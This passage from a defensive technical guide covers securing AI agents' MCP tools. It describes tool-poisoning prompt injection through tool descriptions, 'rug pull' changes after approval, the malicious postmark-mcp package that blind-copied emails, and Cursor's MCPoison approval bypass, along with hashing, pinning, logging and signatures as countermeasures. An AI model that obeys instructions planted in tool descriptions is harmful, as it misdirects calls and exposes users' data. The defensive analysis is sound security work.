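Search can still reduce the danger from instructions inside tool descriptions, because a definition that never reaches the model can't influence it. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 in the agent program OpenClaw and found that attacks through tools succeeded about 16% of the time on gateways with search. On gateways that loaded every tool definition, they succeeded 40.6% to 51.5% of the time, depending on the number of extra tools. Search made no clear difference to attacks placed in the data that tools return.

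This protection probably depends on attackers not writing tool definitions to rank highly in the search. The attacks came from an existing collection, and nothing suggests that they were written that way. ToolHijacker's results suggest that an attacker who did this could get a definition shown to the model fairly reliably.

Filtering out promotional language would be difficult because legitimate developers use it too. PayPal labels its search tool "REQUIRED FIRST STEP" so that models will use it. Anthropic advises developers to write clear names and detailed descriptions so that searches can find their tools. A search program that ranks tools by their text can't directly tell whether a well-described tool works well.

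### Logging and other remedies

With search on demand, two employees who ask the same question may get agents that saw different tools. If one agent issues a wrong refund, a reviewer can't tell from the tool list whether the model ignored `preview_refund` or never saw it. The host should therefore record each search, for example:

```json
{
  "query": "refund a customer's order",
  "ranked": ["orders.refund_order", "orders.get_order", "orders.preview_refund"],
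  "loaded": ["orders.refund_order", "orders.get_order"],
  "called": "orders.refund_order"
}
```

This record shows that the search found the preview tool but ranked it too low to load. The record should also include a copy of each loaded definition, since the source's developers may change them later.

Some systems already provide part of this. When OpenAI's model searches for tools, the response includes a `tool_search_output` item that lists the tools it loaded, and the host can save it. SCOUT also logs each search, but the fields that Saha and colleagues name, such as the number of results and the matching sources, don't show which definitions the model read.

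Returning more results would catch some of the missing tools. On AppWorld, 58% of the tools that Zhang's trained search missed were ranked between 17th and 50th. But *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that giving a model 100 results instead of 10 lowered its accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points and used ten times as many tokens. A second program that reorders the top 50 and passes only a few to the model may work better. Zhang suggests this but didn't test it.

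A host can also load related tools together. The retailer could set its host to add `get_order` and `preview_refund` whenever a search returns `refund_order`. Zhang recommends a similar step for tools that supply each other's inputs, again without testing it. Someone has to maintain the list of which tools load together, which is manageable for a few dangerous tools but probably not for 2,000.

To test its own search, the retailer can have staff mark the tools needed for each of 100 past requests. It should count how often the search returns every marked tool, because a search that finds two out of three would have a decent average score but still leave the agent unable to finish. If the results are poor, the same requests could help train a better search, since Zhang's program learned from fewer than 100 examples.

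A source's developers can still promote their own tool. If the retailer connects two couriers that both offer tracking, its administrator should decide which one handles which parcels and have the host load only that courier's tool. When tools compete, the retailer can index descriptions written by its own staff, which keeps the developers' sales language out of the search. If the host also shows the model those descriptions, the sales language won't affect the model's choice either. The retailer can also vary the order in which the model sees the tools, so that the same one doesn't always benefit from being listed first. Faghih and colleagues tested both orders in their experiment for the same reason.

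## Detecting changes after approval

When the retailer approves a tool, it approves the definition its staff read and the behaviour they tested that day. The source's developers can change either later. Most changes are ordinary maintenance, such as a clearer description or a bug fix. In April 2025 Invariant Labs described a malicious change called a "rug pull", in which a source's developers add instructions for the model to a tool's description after the user has approved the tool.

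A local source changes only when someone, or an automatic update, replaces the program on the retailer's computer. A remote source runs on the vendor's computers, where the vendor can replace its code without changing the address, the credential or the host's settings. The retailer's own update records would not show the change. Totten (2026), in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, warns that a remote source returns whatever definitions its operator chooses that day. Totten's company sells a gateway for MCP sources, but the point holds for any program that someone else runs.

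### Which changes each check can detect

| Definition | Behaviour | Example | What detects the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The vendor moves `orders` to a faster computer | There is nothing to detect |
| Changed | Same | `get_order` gets a new description but keeps its code | Comparing the definition with the approved copy |
| Same | Changed | `get_order` starts sending addresses to an advertising company | Comparing the code, repeating the tests or checking logs |
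| Changed | Changed | `refund_order` switches from euros to cents, and so does its description | Comparing the definition, then testing the tool again |

A tool's new description can be dangerous even if its code stays the same, because instructions planted in the description can misdirect the calls an agent makes to other companies' tools. Invariant Labs points out that the user would then see only trusted tools in the agent's activity.

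If a tool's behaviour changes but its definition doesn't, the host can't detect the change by comparing definitions. The retailer can repeat its behavioural tests on a schedule, but a weekly test detects a change three and a half days late on average, and only if the test triggers the new behaviour.

### Pinning a definition

Pinning means recording exactly what someone approved and rejecting any change until someone approves it. Invariant Labs recommends doing this with a hash, a short code calculated from data. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code however long the tool definition is, and changing one letter of the definition changes the code.

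The host first has to put the definition in a fixed form, because JSON allows the same fields in any order and with any spacing. Metere does this for signed documents, sorting the fields by name so that the signer and the host calculate the code from identical text. A host can do the same with tool definitions. Metere also sorts the items in lists, but a host should leave those in their original order, since the order of an argument's options might influence the model.

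The host should hash the tool's whole definition: the name, title, description, icons, annotations and both schemas, including the descriptions of individual arguments. It should leave out the expiry time and the page bookmark, which belong to the response rather than the tool. The source's `instructions` field needs a separate hash.

Each time the host receives a tool list, it works through these steps before the model sees any of it:

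```
for each tool t from source s:
    h = SHA-256(fixed form of t's full definition)
    if no approved hash exists for (s, t):
        block t until someone reviews it
    else if h equals the approved hash:
        offer t as before
    else:
        block t, show the difference and ask again
```

The host should also keep the approved text, because a hash can show that a definition has changed but not what changed.

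### `refund_order` on day seven

Suppose the retailer approves `refund_order` on day one. On day seven, the host requests the tool list and calculates a hash that doesn't match the approved one. It compares the two definitions and shows the administrator this:

```diff
  "name": "refund_order",
- "description": "Refunds an order. The amount is in euros."
+ "description": "Refunds an order. The amount is in cents."
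```

The name and input schema are the same as before, so `amount` is still a number. A host that compared only those fields would have accepted the change.

The host now has to block calls to the tool as well as the new description. If it kept the old description and allowed calls, the model would send 30 for a €30 refund, and the customer would get 30 cents. The administrator also has to change the host's refund limit of 100, which used to mean €100 and now means €1.

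The administrator can approve the new version after testing it with an invented order, and the host then stores the new text and hash. If a new description shows signs of tool poisoning, the administrator should reject it and stop using the source until the vendor has explained it.

### How soon the host sees a new list

The host can make this comparison only when it requests a fresh list. If it stores the list at 10:00 with a `ttlMs` of 300,000 (five minutes) and relies on that copy, it won't see a 10:01 switch to cents until 10:05 at the earliest. It may take longer, because the Model Context Protocol advises hosts not to treat the expiry time as a schedule for regular checks. If nobody uses the agent between 10:05 and 11:30, the host finds the change at 11:30.

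This delay is dangerous because calls already reach the new code. It doesn't expose the model to a poisoned description, because the model still has the approved one. If the retailer's 40 employees each generate 100 calls spread evenly over an eight-hour day, about 33 calls go out between 10:01 and 10:05. One or two of them would be refunds or address changes.

The delay can also be longer than five minutes. If a request for a new list fails, the protocol allows the host to keep using the stale one. A source can set a much longer expiry time, although the official TypeScript library limits it to 24 hours, according to Model Context Protocol's *Cache responses*. The same library lets a host ignore the stored copy and request a new one. A cautious host could do this before every refund, which would add one request each time. Even then, the source could change its code between sending the list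 and receiving the call.

A change notification could shorten the delay, but a dishonest vendor can change a description without sending one. Hosts have also reportedly ignored notifications that were sent. A user's post on Cursor's forum, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, reports that neither Cursor nor Claude Code loaded a new tool after the source announced it. A host should check the list when a notification arrives, but it shouldn't assume that nothing has changed if it receives none.

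### The Postmark package

In September 2025 a malicious npm package called `postmark-mcp` changed its behaviour without changing its tool definitions. It was a local source that let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery company. Someone unconnected to Postmark had published it under the company's name.

Koi, the security company that reported the package, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of outgoing emails to an outside address. *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, by the security company Snyk, compares version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18 and describes the earlier version as benign and the added line as the only notable difference. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the public software vulnerability database OSV, also gives 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. The OSV entry and Postmark's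 statement may repeat Koi's finding, but Snyk's comparison of the code is good evidence that version 1.0.15 was clean.

The new line was in the code that runs when an agent calls `sendEmail`. In the copy of 1.0.18 that Snyk published, this tool has no description, only a name and a list of inputs, none of which mentions a blind copy. A hash of the definition would therefore have been the same before and after the change. An employee who checked every argument before approving an email would have seen nothing wrong, and the tool's reply named only the intended recipient.

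Network limits might not have helped, because the source only needed to contact Postmark, whose servers then delivered the copies. The retailer could have found the copies in Postmark's email logs, which Snyk advised users to check. It could also have sent a test email before installing each update and checked the log for extra recipients.

Koi estimated that the attacker received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and guessed that each of the resulting 300 organizations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. None of these assumptions comes from measured use. The line was missing from the package's other sending tool, `sendEmailWithTemplate`, so the attacker didn't receive emails sent with that tool.

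Snyk dates the first version of this package to 15 September and the last to 17 September, so all 15 clean versions appeared within about two days. Koi also warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, which is possible but did not happen here. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, so a rule against installing packages less than a month old would have kept it out. Copies already installed kept sending emails to the attacker after the package was removed from npm.

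### Pinning a package

For a local source, the retailer can pin the program as well as the tool definitions. It reviews one version, records a hash of the files and has the host start only that copy. A retailer that had pinned version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` would have kept running that clean version until someone chose to update it.

A version number is a weaker pin than a hash because a developer can set it to any number. Version 1.0.18 of `postmark-mcp` contained a file that gave its version as 1.0.14, and its code reported version 1.0.0 to hosts. A host that watched the reported version for changes could easily have missed the update.

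The pin should also cover the libraries the program uses. The `postmark-mcp` package listed five and accepted newer releases of each, so two computers that installed the same version of the package a week apart could have ended up with different code. A lock file, which records the exact version of every library, prevents this.

None of this works for a remote source, because the retailer has no copy of the program to pin. The retailer can ask the vendor for advance notice of changes or for a fixed version at a separate address, but it has to trust the vendor not to change that version.

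### An approval attached to a name

The editor Cursor had a flaw that let someone replace an approved source without the user approving the change. Cursor reads a file in each project that lists the name of each MCP source and the command that starts it, and it asked the user to approve each source once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor linked this approval to the source's name and didn't check whether the command had changed.

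An attacker who could edit a shared project could therefore add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace it with a malicious one. Cursor would run the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without prompting for approval again. Researchers at the security company Check Point called the flaw MCPoison.

The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected and rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needed permission to change the shared project or a way to write files on the victim's computer. Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. A US government assessment added to the record on 4 August listed no known exploitation.

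Pinning the tool definitions wouldn't have prevented this attack, because a host has to start a local source before it can request a tool list. The malicious command would have run before there was anything to compare. The host should also store the approved command and its arguments, and check that neither has changed before it starts the program.

### What a signature proves

A developer can sign a tool definition so that hosts can check where it came from. The developer puts the definition in a fixed form and uses a private key to calculate a signature from it. The host checks the signature with the matching public key, which it must already have from a trusted source. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), proposed in 2025, would add signed, versioned tool definitions to MCP.

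As with a signed Agent Card, a valid signature shows who signed the text and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is true. If the developers of `orders` sign a description of `get_order` that leaves out the advertising company, the signature is valid but the description is misleading. The tool's code can also change without invalidating the signature on its definition. The person behind `postmark-mcp` could have signed the definition of `sendEmail` once and used the same signature for both the clean and the malicious versions.

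An old signature can also remain valid after the developers correct a mistake in the definition. If a gateway between the host and the source keeps sending the earlier definition, it will still pass the signature check. The signed text therefore needs a version number or an expiry date, and the host has to refuse anything older than the version it last approved.

A host has to check what a signature covers. The signed document in Metere's admission system contains no tool definitions, so `refund_order` could switch to cents on day seven and the signature would still be valid.

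Signatures work best together with pinning. If the new description of `refund_order` has a valid signature from the vendor, the administrator knows the vendor made the change and can concentrate on reviewing its content. If the signature is invalid, the host can reject the change without asking anyone.

### Stores that review definitions

An app store can review a definition once for all its users and keep serving the approved copy. OpenAI used to do this strictly. *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a rule that tool names, signatures and descriptions were "locked for safety" after publication. Developers had to resubmit the app for review to change them.

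This could surprise honest developers. In the forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reported changing one tool description after publication and finding that ChatGPT kept using the old one, even after a reinstallation. A reply explained that ChatGPT was using a reviewed snapshot. But the store froze only the definitions. According to another thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, calls still went to the developer's live server, so the developer could change what a tool did without a new review.

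OpenAI has since relaxed the rule. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a daily scan of each published MCP server. Changes that qualify go live once they pass automated checks, without the developer having to submit a new package. If the checks flag a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps the previously approved definition. A new tool stays unavailable until it is approved. Removed tools disappear after the next scan. Developers can correct a flagged definition or appeal to OpenAI's review team.

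Developers can now correct a bad description within a day, or sooner if they request a scan. But a changed description may reach users after only an automated check, and published tests give little reason to rely on these scanners. An attacker who passed the first review could later submit a small change and hope the scanner misses it.

Keeping an approved definition can also cause a mismatch. If the vendor of `orders` switched `refund_order` to cents just after a daily scan, the model could keep reading "euros" for almost a day. OpenAI tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the approved schemas until the new definition is live. But the schema here is the same in both versions, so a developer could follow that advice and still issue wrong refunds. A safer method is to add a new argument called `amount_cents` and keep accepting the old one until every host has the new definition.

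### How often to ask again

Strict pinning produces many approval prompts. After the fix to Cursor, Charikov and colleagues found that adding a single space to a source's configuration required a new approval. This rule is reasonable for a command that runs on someone's computer and rarely changes. Tool descriptions probably change more often, and people who see many harmless changes may start approving all of them.

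Suppose each of the retailer's 400 tools changes its definition twice a year, which is about three changes per working day. If the host asks all 40 employees about each change, they see more than 120 prompts a day in total, and most of them have no way to judge whether to approve a change. If it asks one administrator, who spends five minutes on each change, the work takes about 15 minutes a day. The administrator should decide once for everyone, and the host should block the changed tool until then.

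The fixed form already prevents prompts about spacing between fields. The host shouldn't ignore small changes inside a description, because one word can change a unit from euros to cents. It should also check the descriptions of minor tools, since instructions planted in a harmless lookup tool's description can affect calls to `refund_order`. It can accept some changes without a prompt, such as the removal of a tool. For sources that the retailer's own developers maintain, it could also accept a new definition that matches the one they reviewed before release.

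Prompts for individual calls compete for attention with reviews of changed definitions. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users have been able to choose since June 2026 whether connected apps ask for permission always, before making any changes, or only before important changes. Administrators control the defaults on business accounts. These settings only cover permission for calls, so the administrator still has to review a changed definition before the model sees it.
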